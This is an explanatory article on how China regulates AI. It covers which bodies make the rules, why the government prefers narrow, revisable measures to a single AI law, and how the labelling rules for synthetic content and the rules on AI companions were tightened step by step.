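# China's approach to AI governance: flexible rules, gradual tightening and controllability in use

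## What is distinctive about China's approach, and who makes the rules?

China governs artificial intelligence (AI) through separate rules, most of which each cover one kind of online service, such as recommendation feeds, tools that fabricate faces and voices, chatbots or virtual companions. The country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has led the writing of these rules since 2021. China has no overarching AI law, although the government plans to speed up work on one, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda*. Chinese leaders say they want AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable", and they also want the industry to grow quickly.

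In *Progressive AI regulation*, Zhang Linghan (2026), a professor who heads an AI law institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, describes Chinese regulation as problem-driven, application-oriented and iterative. Problem-driven means that regulators act on risks they can already observe, "rather than hypothetical future scenarios". Application-oriented means that the rules depend more on how people use a technology than on its technical design. Iterative means that each measure builds on earlier ones. In 2022, for instance, rules on "deep synthesis", the official Chinese term for deepfakes and similar media, required providers to label synthetic content. Separate labelling measures and supporting national standards added detail in 2025.

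Some Western rules, by contrast, place duties on the developers of very powerful models because of disasters that have not happened. Tom Abram, a researcher at France's Foundation for Strategic Research, writes in ISDP's *Why we should cooperate with China on AI regulation* (2026) that the EU, at least until recently, concentrated more on systemic and long-term risks, while Beijing picks out identifiable risks in particular applications. Abram's explanation is less flattering to Beijing than Zhang's. Abram thinks the priority is social stability and Party control over information, which makes a deepfake or chatbot that could set off a public incident an obvious target.

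China's binding rules are mostly use-based, meaning that they apply to a service because of what it does and whom it reaches. Capability-based rules instead apply to a model because of how powerful it is, which legislators often measure by the computation used to train it. Zhang acknowledges that the use-based method is harder to apply to generative AI, because a general-purpose system can cause trouble unpredictably and in many settings at once. The 2023 rules on generative AI dealt with this by regulating mainly the service, which left developers room to keep improving the underlying model.

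### Three ideas and some definitions

China favors flexibility over formalism, preferring narrow rules that officials can revise and apply with discretion to one comprehensive statute with fixed definitions. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, calls this a "small-incision" approach. Xue Lan, who chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, argues with two co-authors that bureaucratic regulators are inherently limited in responding to rapid technical change, and proposes matching the regulatory tool to the type of risk. This school of thought, "agile governance", dominates Chinese scholarship on the subject, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

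Gradualism means introducing soft or provisional rules first and tighter ones as experience accumulates. China's top legislature has adopted the phrase "tolerant, cautious and gradual" for its work on AI, as MLex reported in *China treads carefully on AI legislation amid US rivalry* (2024).

Controllability, the requirement that AI stay under control, does not specify who should have that control. It can mean that people can direct a system, that the state can govern what the system produces, or that China does not depend on foreigners for the technology. Xi Jinping was already using the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" in 2018.

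In debates about the worst outcomes of AI, a catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm, such as mass deaths, though particular laws set their own thresholds. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. An accident that killed a million people would be catastrophic but not existential. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The resulting harm depends on what the system can do and what it has access to.

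A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at the time. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone can then run or alter it, and the developer cannot recall it. This makes use-based rules harder to apply, because a private copy may never become a public service. An AI agent can answer questions and also carry out tasks by planning steps and using tools, such as a web browser or a company's files.

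### Who does what

Article 3 of the *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), in China Daily's English text, places lawmaking under the Communist Party's leadership. Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese AI policy, says real political power lies with the Party, which exercises it through direct reporting lines and through Party committees inside state bodies. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, he adds that the top bodies give direction and approval but seldom work on the details of regulatory requirements.

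The National People's Congress (the national legislature) and its Standing Committee pass statutes. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations and the main development plans, including the 2017 plan for a new generation of AI and the 2025 "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy. Agencies one level below the State Council issue almost all the AI rules.

The CAC is the most important of these agencies. It is both a state regulator and the office of a Party body, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi once chaired and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs. The CAC's director is also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026). These Party ties help explain why the CAC's early AI rules concentrated on politically sensitive content. Sheehan reports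 that over roughly the past two years the CAC and its subordinate bodies have broadened their focus to include psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the practical risks of agents.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees industrial uses of AI, co-signs the CAC's rules and supplies much of the technical work behind them. It can also take the lead, as it did in April 2026 when it issued measures on AI ethics review with nine other institutions, which aisafetychina reported in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, had a small role until ChatGPT was released. The leadership then apparently asked it to coordinate AI policy across ministries. Nobody announced this publicly, and outsiders cannot tell how well the coordination works, but the NDRC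 has been the second signatory on key regulations since mid-2023.

TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards, handles most of the technical detail. It also publishes the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists AI risks and responses. Provinces and cities carry out national plans in their own way. In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, Cheng and Lim (2025) find that these local governments rely more on subsidies, tax breaks and grants than on coercion. Courts have little part in drafting. The Supreme People's Court may submit bills to the legislature, but Chen and Xu (2025) list no court among the issuing bodies in *State, Society, and Market*, a study of who shapes Chinese AI governance.

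The Asia Society briefing describes this system as "fragmented by design", with agencies that pursue overlapping agendas and check one another. An important consequence for catastrophic risk is that no Chinese body both specialises in evaluating frontier models and has authority over the security, industrial and military agencies that would have to act on its findings.

### Which instruments bind

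Chinese AI rules form a ladder, with statutes at the top and advisory documents at the bottom.

| Instrument | Issuer | Does it bind? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Yes | Cybersecurity Law |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Yes, below statutes | Regulations on the Protection of Minors in Cyberspace |
| Departmental measure | CAC and ministries | Yes, below statutes and administrative regulations | Interim Measures on generative AI services (2023) |
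| National standard | Standards authorities, with drafting by committees such as TC260 | Only if mandatory | Standards supporting the 2025 labelling measures |
| Guideline or opinion | CAC, ministries and other authoritative bodies | Creates no legal duties by itself | CAC guideline on a "minors' mode" for apps (2024) |

A rule's rank in the legal hierarchy determines what it can do. Under the Legislation Law, only a statute can define crimes and their punishments, so the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) cannot create a criminal offence by issuing a measure. Statutes also take longer to pass, because the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress normally deliberates on a bill at three meetings before voting, and the public ordinarily has at least 30 days to comment on the draft.

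The same law formally provides for gradual lawmaking. If a matter requires a statute and none exists, the legislature may in many cases authorise the State Council to regulate it first, normally for no more than five years. Once the regulation has been tested in practice and "conditions are ripe", the legislature must pass a law. The procedure does not cover CAC measures, but it shows that testing rules before passing a statute is an ordinary part of Chinese lawmaking. Abram points to the same approach in the regulation of commercial space activities.

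China regulates AI mainly through departmental measures. Rules from different State Council departments have equal force, according to China Justice Observer's translation of the 2015 text of the Legislation Law. This gives agencies a reason to sign rules together instead of issuing competing ones. Seven bodies jointly issued the 2023 measures on generative AI.

Standards are harder to classify as binding or voluntary. The *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), in Lexis China's translation, divides national standards into mandatory ones, which organisations must follow, and recommended ones, which the state only encourages. All industry and local standards are recommended. But a document without legal force can still determine what companies do. Chen and Xu list TC260's 2024 requirements for generative AI services as an industry standard in one table and as a guideline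 in another. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated the requirements, says Chinese AI companies "must adopt" the document's procedures. These descriptions are compatible because the CAC runs mandatory registration and testing and relies on technical standards to specify the tests.

### The meaning of *anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) in that TC260 document can be translated as either "security" or "safety". Chen and Xu write of its "security requirements", while CSET writes of "safety risks".

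Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *Anquan* Is the Same"), explains that the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. In engineering, safety roughly concerns harm that a system does to its surroundings, and security concerns harm that threats in the surroundings do to the system. A self-driving car that misreads the road although no part has failed has a safety problem, while one that an attacker takes over remotely has a security problem. Britain drew on this distinction in February 2025 when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, with more emphasis on national security and crime. Zhao wants Chinese engineers to use another word, *anbao*, for security, but would keep the established names of laws and standards.

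Decoding China's *Security* explains that, in Party usage, state security also includes consolidating the Party's own rule. The TC260 document accordingly covers algorithmic bias and personal data leaks alongside guidance on how a chatbot should answer questions about China's political system. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) concludes that key parts of the official view are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies".

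The list of harms that follows the term "AI safety" in a Chinese document is usually the best guide to its meaning. A reader who assumes the term always means preventing accidents will overestimate the common ground with Western safety researchers. It isn't always a euphemism for censorship either, since the 2025 version of TC260's Framework includes loss of control and the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Some translators avoid choosing between "safety" and "security", as ChinAI does in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

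### Neither China nor "the West" is a single actor

Chen and Xu use two case studies, on the protection of minors and on online content, to challenge the view, common in foreign commentary, that Chinese AI governance is the work of one state with one purpose, the survival of the regime. They sorted laws, policy papers, standards and company terms by who issued them, which social norms they expressed and what tools they used.

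Companies and the public mattered in both cases. In 2021 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, limited verified users under 14 on its Chinese app Douyin to 40 minutes a day and blocked them overnight. Tencent and Kuaishou, two large technology companies, helped draft a 2022 standard on AI applications for minors. In 2024 a popular video blogger invented a story about finding a Chinese pupil's lost homework in a Paris restaurant. The police imposed administrative penalties, but the platforms did more damage by permanently banning accounts that had earned an estimated 20 million to 100 million yuan a year. Chen and Xu attribute the severity of the bans partly to advertisers, who do not want their products to appear near a known fabrication.

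These cases show that firms and citizens can shape the content of rules, but not that they can overrule the Party. LeidenAsiaCentre (2025) calls Chinese AI policymaking "highly contested". But parents, companies and the Party largely agree about protecting children, so that example does not show who prevails when they disagree. Chen and Xu leave politically sensitive fields for separate study, and they accept that Chinese social organisations operate under significant state control. Cheng and Lim find that the state usually holds only minority stakes in private AI firms and leaves daily business to their managers, though they caution that public documents do not capture every channel of influence.

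"The West" is an even looser category. A Lowy Institute commentary attributes a common "risk framing" to Western governments and cites both the US AI Bill of Rights of 2022 and the EU AI Act, although the first is non-binding guidance and the second is binding law. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares official texts from 2023 to 2025 and finds that the EU, the United States and China share words such as "safety" and "risk" but build them into very different systems. The EU sorts AI systems by risk and ties its rules to fundamental rights. A June 2026 US executive order asks developers of certain frontier models for up to 30 days of access before release, but participation is voluntary. Asia Society finds fragmentation in the US as well as in China, noting that the US centre with the most experience of testing frontier models has no power to stop a release.

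## Why does China use many narrow rules instead of one AI law?

Chinese officials have two stock phrases for this way of making law, and they use both well beyond AI. A "small-incision" (*xiao qiekou*) rule deals with one problem in a few articles. "Small, fast and flexible" (*xiao kuai ling*) refers to drafting short texts that officials can produce quickly and revise easily. Wu Zeng, a vice minister of justice, told a press conference in May 2026 that the government relies on both to respond quickly, Huanqiu reported. Wu also mentioned rules on supplying cruise ships in port and on intellectual property disputes involving foreigners. China's narrow AI rules therefore partly reflect how its government usually makes law. The State Council twice planned a full AI statute, but neither plan lasted, and the government still uses narrow rules.

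### How a narrow rule gets its force

A departmental measure has little power by itself. The Legislation Law bars ministries from adding to people's duties or reducing their rights without a basis in a statute or a State Council act. The State Council also caps the fines that ministries can create in their own measures, usually at 100,000 yuan. To work within both limits, the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI use the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law as their legal basis, and a company that breaks the measures faces the penalties in those statutes. Where the statutes provide none, regulators can issue a warning, order a correction and, if the company refuses, suspend the service.

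Companies can read "interim" as notice that the 2023 measures may change, but the measures have no expiry date. China collected value-added tax under "interim" regulations from 1994 until a statute replaced them in January 2026.

Many duties in the measures are broad. For instance, companies must take "effective measures" to improve their training data, but the text does not define what counts as effective. Under TC260's 2024 requirements, a company should not collect data from a source if more than 5% of the data is illegal or harmful. Standard-setters can change that threshold without amending the measures. *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, notes that following even a recommended standard can bring a presumption of compliance or count as favourable evidence in legal proceedings. In August 2026, an official said China had formulated nearly 200 key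 AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026).

Legislators also insert AI clauses into statutes on other subjects. Wang and colleagues list proposals in finance, road traffic, environmental protection and academic degrees. For academic degrees, drafters considered whether a student who has AI write a dissertation should lose the degree.

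The amended Cybersecurity Law is the most prominent example. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC) adopted the amendment in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The new Article 20 commits the state to supporting research on AI theory and algorithms and to building up training data and computing infrastructure. It also commits the state to improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. The article's second paragraph encourages using AI to improve cybersecurity.

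These are all tasks for the state. Article 20 gives companies no new duties, defines no category of AI and sets no penalties. In a July 2026 interview with Legal Daily, a newspaper for the legal profession, Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the law institute of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called the amendment a solid legal basis for trustworthy, reliable and controllable AI. That is reasonable as a description of regulators' authority, because they can now cite a statute that names the supervision of AI as a state task, but the amendment gives users no protection they could enforce.

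The amendment raised the maximum fine for the most serious security failures from 1 million yuan to 10 million, which may matter more in practice than its AI clause. Because the generative AI measures use the Cybersecurity Law's penalties, this general change can make a narrow rule more costly to break without changing the rule itself.

### The AI law that has not arrived

In June 2023 the State Council listed a draft AI Law in its annual legislative plan among the bills it was preparing to send to the Standing Committee. The May 2024 plan listed it again, but no bill followed.

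Wang Hongyu set out the "tolerant, cautious and gradual" approach in a speech that MLex reported in November 2024. Wang directed research at the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, the office that was studying a possible AI law, and wanted more consensus before legislating. In the meantime, existing statutes or judicial interpretations could settle new questions, such as whether developers may train models on copyrighted work. The State Council's 2025 plan then dropped the draft law and referred only to advancing legislation on the "healthy development" of AI.

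Officials gave no public reason for the change, but lobbying is a plausible one. Companies had argued that existing laws were enough, and that US chip restrictions and the lead of American rivals made growth more urgent than regulation. MLex judged that lawmakers seemed receptive. In early 2026, Changhao Wei, who follows the legislature for the newsletter NPC Observer, reviewed its committees' year-end reports and still found no meaningful news on the AI law, a recurring proposal, according to *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*.

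Officials returned to the subject of AI legislation in 2026, but their commitments differed. In March Zhao Leji, the chairman of the Standing Committee, told the annual session that the legislature would step up research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). Three days later the justice minister, He Rong, also promised faster research, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). The State Council's plan, published in May, went further, calling for faster progress on "comprehensive" legislation for the healthy development of AI.

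The NPC Standing Committee's legislative plan for 2026 is less definite. Under its passage on AI, quoted in Legal Daily, the bodies concerned are to continue research and drafting, and the Standing Committee will arrange deliberation "as circumstances allow". Zhi places this in the plan's preparatory category. The Standing Committee has therefore not committed to a first reading on any date.

The most direct statement came from the NDRC, the economic planning agency. On 31 July its spokesman, Jiang Yi, said the agency would speed up the passage of "the AI Law" through the legislative process, Securities Times reported. In August Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, described an earlier stage, telling a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, according to a Reuters article published in The Straits Times as *How China is preparing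 for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, said China would sum up its experience of governing AI and speed up "foundational, comprehensive" legislation. Caixin reported that Wang also promised further laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, along with safety standards and ethical norms for the technology's whole life cycle. The life-cycle promise concerns the standards and norms; Wang did not say that the statute itself would regulate AI from training to retirement.

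None of these officials gave a date for a draft. Since a bill normally goes through three readings, China is very unlikely to have an AI law before 2027.

A comprehensive law would probably be added on top of the narrow rules, most of which would stay in force. Wang Ruomeng announced both kinds of legislation together, as did the State Council in its 2026 plan. MLex's summary of that plan lists data, computing power, algorithms, property rights, cybersecurity, supply chains and major applications as subjects for separate work.

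### What the scholars would put in it

Because there is no official text, drafts by academics give the best idea of the options. Two have had the most attention. A team led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote the Model AI Law, first published in 2023 and revised since. Zhang Linghan, who describes Chinese regulation as problem-driven and iterative, led the group that published the Scholars' Draft in March 2024. MLex describes both groups as linked to the government, but the government has endorsed neither draft. Zhejiang University added its own proposal in October 2026.

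| | Model AI Law | Scholars' Draft |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Permit for anything on a "negative list"; filing for the rest | No negative list; extra duties for some systems |
| Risk tiers | Two, depending on whether an activity is on the list | "Critical AI", ordinary AI, and separate rules for special uses |
| Relief for developers | Reduced or no liability for some free, open-source providers | Training on copyrighted data counts as fair use under certain conditions |

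The Model AI Law would leave the contents of the negative list to a national AI authority. Wang and colleagues call this draft centralised and precautionary, and the Scholars' Draft flexible and tiered. The contrast is real but can mislead, because public generative AI services in China already go through a filing process that works much like an approval. The draft's effect would depend largely on the length of the list. A short list could free many of these services from the filing process, while a long one would extend permits to systems that need none today.

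The second version of the Model AI Law also attaches conditions to its open-source relief. Someone who gives away code modules for AI development avoids liability only if they clearly explain the modules' functions and safety risks. A person or organisation that gives away AI as open source must show that its compliance system meets national standards.

The Scholars' Draft defines "critical AI" to include systems used in critical infrastructure and systems that seriously affect a person's life, liberty or dignity. It also includes foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products, above a certain level of computing power, parameters or scale of use. The first two categories are defined by use and the third largely by capability, so leading Chinese scholars were willing to combine the two methods in 2024.

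### The case for narrow rules first

Speed is the easiest advantage of narrow rules to demonstrate. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. The CAC published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, and the final measures took effect on 15 August, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Most of its duties were due to apply later, and some have since been delayed. The comparison somewhat overstates China's advantage, because the EU law covers far more, including hiring, credit and policing, and an elected parliament had to agree to it.

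Narrow rules also spare legislators from having to write one lasting definition of AI. The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models, and legislators had to add one during the negotiations. But narrow definitions become outdated too. China's rules on deep synthesis, which took effect in January 2023, cover software that generates text and dialogue. Chatbots fell under those rules and, seven months later, under the generative AI measures as well. The CAC did not have to wait for anyone to amend the older rules, but companies now have two overlapping sets of duties.

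Narrow rules give industry room to negotiate. In the CAC's first draft on generative AI, providers had to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. If a model produced prohibited content, they had three months to stop it from recurring, through further training or similar means. Under the final version, providers must take "effective measures" to improve the data, and the three-month limit is gone. The final version also exempts research and development that does not reach the public. Officials defended this leniency with the slogan "lack of development is the greatest insecurity," as quoted by MLex.

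Zhi argues in Legal Daily that rules for particular fields can be more exact because AI differs so much between industries, whereas a law that tries to cover everything risks offering only empty principles. Court cases, local legislation and experimental rules can meanwhile provide experience for a later national law.

Local experiments have had mixed results. Wang and colleagues find that provincial and municipal AI regulations, such as Shanghai's, mostly repeat existing provisions and promote local industry without creating new legal norms. In their case studies of self-driving cars and financial AI, however, local pilots did feed into national standards. Self-driving trials produce accidents, near misses and traffic data that regulators can study, while a city regulation that only promotes the AI industry produces little such evidence.

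Zhi also argues that before passing a comprehensive law, legislators should understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how well the current rules work. These conditions are sensible, but Zhi gives no test for deciding when China has met them, so the law could be delayed indefinitely as AI keeps changing. Some Chinese scholars want legislation sooner. Sun and Yusufu (2026), in *Global Legislative Developments in AI Governance*, argue that liability after the event has limited effect against deep-seated, cumulative risks. They want preventive law early in a technology's development, including emergency shut-off mechanisms for critical systems. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, also called for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

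### Discretion and its costs

Loose rules let regulators adapt, but they also let them decide, case by case, whom to punish and how hard. *High Wire* (2024), by Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, describes Chinese regulation as a pyramid. The leaders at the top cannot watch every industry, so the agencies below them look for signals of what the leaders want. While the leaders favour growth, agencies hold back and problems build up. When the leaders show alarm, agencies compete to show their zeal and enforce the rules too harshly. Investment suffers, the leaders change their signal, and enforcement relaxes again.

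Her main evidence is the campaign against internet companies. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a payments and lending company, two days before trading was due to start. In 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, and in 2022 the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan. Beijing then began reassuring the same industry. Wang and colleagues quote her as saying she expects the AI rules to "remain broad and vague".

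In a separate article, *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Angela Zhang argues that China's AI measures and early court decisions give the public little protection and serve mainly to signal state support for the industry. This leniency may help Chinese companies in the short run, but it could also leave regulators behind the technology until accidents or even disasters occur. This complaint and the opposite one, that regulation is too harsh, can both be true if regulators move through a cycle of lax and harsh phases. In that case, companies can't assume that a few years of light enforcement will continue, and the public can't count on protection during those years.

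The narrow form of the rules may not be to blame for the swings in enforcement. The competition regulator fined Alibaba under the Anti-Monopoly Law, which has been in force since 2008. The CAC fined Didi under the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. All four are broad national statutes of the kind that critics of narrow rules want for AI, and they did not prevent the swings. So although the platform campaign is good evidence that Chinese enforcement is volatile, it gives little reason to think that one AI law would steady it.

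Citizens have some rights, but most come from laws other than the AI rules. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, people can ask for an explanation of an automated decision that greatly affects them, and can refuse a decision made by automated means alone. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court, relying on the Civil Code, awarded a voice actor 250,000 yuan because companies had used an AI copy of the actor's voice without permission. The generative AI measures offer users little beyond ways to complain.

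Challenging the regulator is harder. Under the Administrative Litigation Law, a company can sue over a particular penalty and ask the court to examine a guideline the penalty is based on. The company cannot ask the court to examine a departmental measure in the same way, and most binding AI rules are departmental measures. Moving them into a statute would not open them to this kind of challenge, because Chinese courts cannot strike down statutes either. A new law would help citizens only if legislators wrote rights into it.

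Chinese scholars who favour the gradual path have answers to parts of this criticism. Ding Xiaodong, a law professor at Renmin University who has compared Chinese, American and European AI law, argues that the risks of AI depend on the setting, and that China should regulate by setting rather than rush into a unified law. On this view, a single set of risk categories would treat different problems the same way. Zhi's remark about empty principles also offers a reply to the charge of vagueness, since a general law is often vaguer than a specific one. This is true of a rule on how to label a synthetic video, but a duty to take "effective measures" is just as open in a narrow text as in a wide one.

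Zhi also accepts much of the criticism. In the Legal Daily interview, he proposes moving the rules on algorithm filing, transparency and security assessment from departmental measures into higher-ranking law to give them more authority. He also wants clearer responsibilities for developers, providers and users, and better remedies for people who suffer harm. However, his first priority is access to data, algorithms and computing power, and he says legislation should emphasize encouraging innovation. A law with these priorities might do more to remove obstacles for companies than to restrain officials.

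In the same interview, Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, comes closer to Angela Zhang's concern. Dai thinks an AI law should mainly set out who has the power to decide each kind of question and by what procedure. Such a law would bind regulators as well as companies, and companies could rely on it more than on the current policy mood. It would do less to limit the swings Angela Zhang describes, because those begin with signals from the Party leadership, which ranks above the agencies the law would govern.

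## How are the rules tightened step by step?

Chinese officials tested policies in stages long before they regulated AI. Typically, a few cities or provinces try out a policy, the government issues provisional rules based on the results, and national rules follow if the leadership is satisfied. The best-known examples are the special economic zones, such as Shenzhen, which began seeking foreign investors in 1980. Heilmann (2008), in *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise*, calls this "experimentation under hierarchy", because local governments take the initiative within a process that the central leadership controls. Heilmann (2009), in *Maximum Tinkering under Uncertainty*, attributes the adaptability of China's economy to an unusual mix of wide experimentation and long-term priorities.

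Heilmann found that policy experiments worked well in sectors where political elites could benefit from new private and international business. They largely failed to provide social goods, which need active public supervision and strict enforcement by the central government. In AI policy, officials want both to help an industry grow and to protect the people who use its products. If the older pattern holds, they will find it easier to promote growth than to protect users.

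Local governments used to supply most of the policy ideas. VoxChina's *Laboratories of Autocracy* traces policies first proposed between 2004 and 2020 and finds that roughly 80% began locally. Under Xi Jinping, the center has taken more of the initiative. Tsai and Lin's *A Supplement to Heilmann's "Experimentation Under Hierarchy"* describes a process in which a central document first permits local governments to experiment, and they then report back on their experience. *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China* examines two cities' efforts to attract foreign investment and concludes that pressure from above has made experimentation an obligation instead of a choice.

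The main AI rules are even more centralized. The CAC writes them in Beijing, and they apply nationwide from the day they take effect. Regulators can therefore learn from every company at once, but they have no unregulated city for comparison, so it is hard to tell what a rule has changed. The rules are experimental mainly because officials expect to revise or add to them.

### Five sets of rules, 2022–2026

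| Rules | In force | Problem | What they reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Personalized feeds could displace official news, manipulate opinion and hide how platforms make decisions | Platforms' existing duties to police content; an earlier duty to label fabricated audio and video |
| Deep synthesis | January 2023 | Realistic fake images, voices and videos | Algorithm filing; labels, extended to more kinds of content |
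| Generative AI | August 2023 | General-purpose systems could cause trouble in many settings at once | Filing, content controls and labels |
| Labelling of AI content | September 2025 | Synthetic material still circulated as authentic | The division into visible and hidden labels from the deep synthesis rules |
| Anthropomorphic (human-like) AI services | July 2026 | Users could become emotionally dependent on AI companions | Filing, labels and training-data duties; anti-addiction tools from video games |

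Each set of rules adds to the earlier ones, which stay in force. Some of the recommendation rules were too vague to enforce, such as the requirement that platforms "actively transmit positive energy". But the rules did lead platforms to let users turn recommendations off, and they created the algorithm registry that regulators later adapted for generative AI. CAC officials also learned from this early work what information was useful and which interventions were technically feasible, according to a 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

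Zhang Linghan presents the whole sequence as a response to concrete problems, but the rules on anthropomorphic AI fit that description only partly. Some of the evidence was Chinese: in a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI and not with real people, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). But the most influential cases of serious harm were American. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, report that Chinese policy discussions often cited the suicide of a Florida teenager who had grown attached to a character on the Character.ai app. China had seen no incident with comparable publicity. Chinese regulators can evidently act on harm abroad as well as at home.

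A non-binding document also preceded the rules on anthropomorphic AI. In September 2025, version 2.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework listed dependence on such AI as a risk. The CAC published draft rules about three months later and final ones in April 2026.

Further draft rules, on "digital virtual humans", would cover a character's appearance as well as its conversation, according to Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* ("Anthropomorphic AI Interaction: Regulatory Focus and Compliance Boundaries").

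### Labelling, from a principle to a file format

Labelling AI-generated content is the oldest of these duties. In 2019 three agencies required a "prominent" label on fabricated audio and video made with deep learning or virtual reality, but they set no technical standard for prominence, according to the Oxford China Policy Lab's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026). The recommendation rules then made platforms responsible too, requiring them to label any unlabelled synthetic material they found before circulating it further.

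The deep synthesis rules, issued in 2022, extended the labeling duty to text, images and virtual scenes. Providers had to put a hidden technical mark in synthetic content and a visible label on content that might confuse the public.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) turned these principles into instructions. A video needs a visible notice at the beginning and around the player, and an audio file needs a spoken notice or a sound signal. The hidden label goes into the file's metadata (descriptive information stored with the content) and includes the provider's name or code and a content number. The measures encourage but do not require digital watermarks, which are harder to remove because they are part of the content itself.

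Platforms that publish other people's content must check each file's metadata. If the metadata identifies the file as synthetic, the platform tells viewers that it is. If the metadata is missing but the user declares that AI made the content, the platform tells viewers that it may be synthetic. If the user declares nothing but the platform detects signs of AI, it labels the content as suspected synthetic.

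Users can ask a provider for a file without the visible label, though the hidden label stays in the file. The provider may agree if a user agreement spells out the user's labelling duties, and the provider must keep records for at least six months.

The Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025) took effect on 1 September 2025, the same day as these measures. OCPL calls it China's first mandatory national standard on AI. It sets measurable requirements, such as the size of a visible label, and specifies how to embed metadata in different file types. The timing was an improvement on 2023, when companies waited months after the generative AI measures for TC260 to explain how to test their models.

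Officials also made the labeling system easier to follow. Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's network technology bureau, described the drafting in an article that Geopolitechs translated as *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. Leading platforms tested the labels before the rules were final. To save storage and processing, the hidden label records only the most recent platform to carry a file, although a full history would make the file easier to trace. Text can carry a small "AI" in the corner, and audio can carry the letters "AI" in Morse code.

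Yu says that platforms have no mandatory duty to detect synthetic content, while OCPL says they must actively detect it. The measures are closer to Yu's reading. They require platforms to check metadata and to add a notice if they find other traces of synthetic content, but don't specify how thorough or accurate detection must be. OCPL found that many AI-generated videos remained unlabelled in June 2026, while platforms wrongly flagged some human artists and writers.

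Enforcement became more visible in 2026. In February the authorities announced penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026). The campaign covered missing labels as well as deception, including invented incidents and the impersonation of public figures.

In April the CAC turned to the companies that supply the tools. It named three ByteDance products: the video editor Jianying (the Chinese version of CapCut), the image and video generator Jimeng AI, and the companion app Maoxiang. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the regulator cited the Cybersecurity Law, the generative AI measures and the labelling measures. Both sets of measures rely on other laws and rules for their penalties. Local authorities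 summoned the operators, issued warnings, ordered corrections and penalized the staff responsible. Reuters noted that the CAC gave no details of those penalties.

The CAC did not explain exactly how the labels had failed either. OCPL reports that Jimeng AI watermarked free users' output but not paying subscribers'. The exemption for users who ask for unmarked files may permit this, if the company meets the exemption's conditions. Without more detail from the regulator, other companies can't tell whether selling unmarked files is acceptable.

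### What changes between a draft and the final text

The CAC normally publishes a draft for comment, and companies and scholars have the most visible influence at this stage. The April 2023 draft on generative AI drew pushback from China's AI policy community that the Carnegie paper calls unprecedented. Scholars held roundtables and published proposed amendments. Baidu, which had released an invitation-only chatbot a month earlier, lobbied quietly, as did other large companies.

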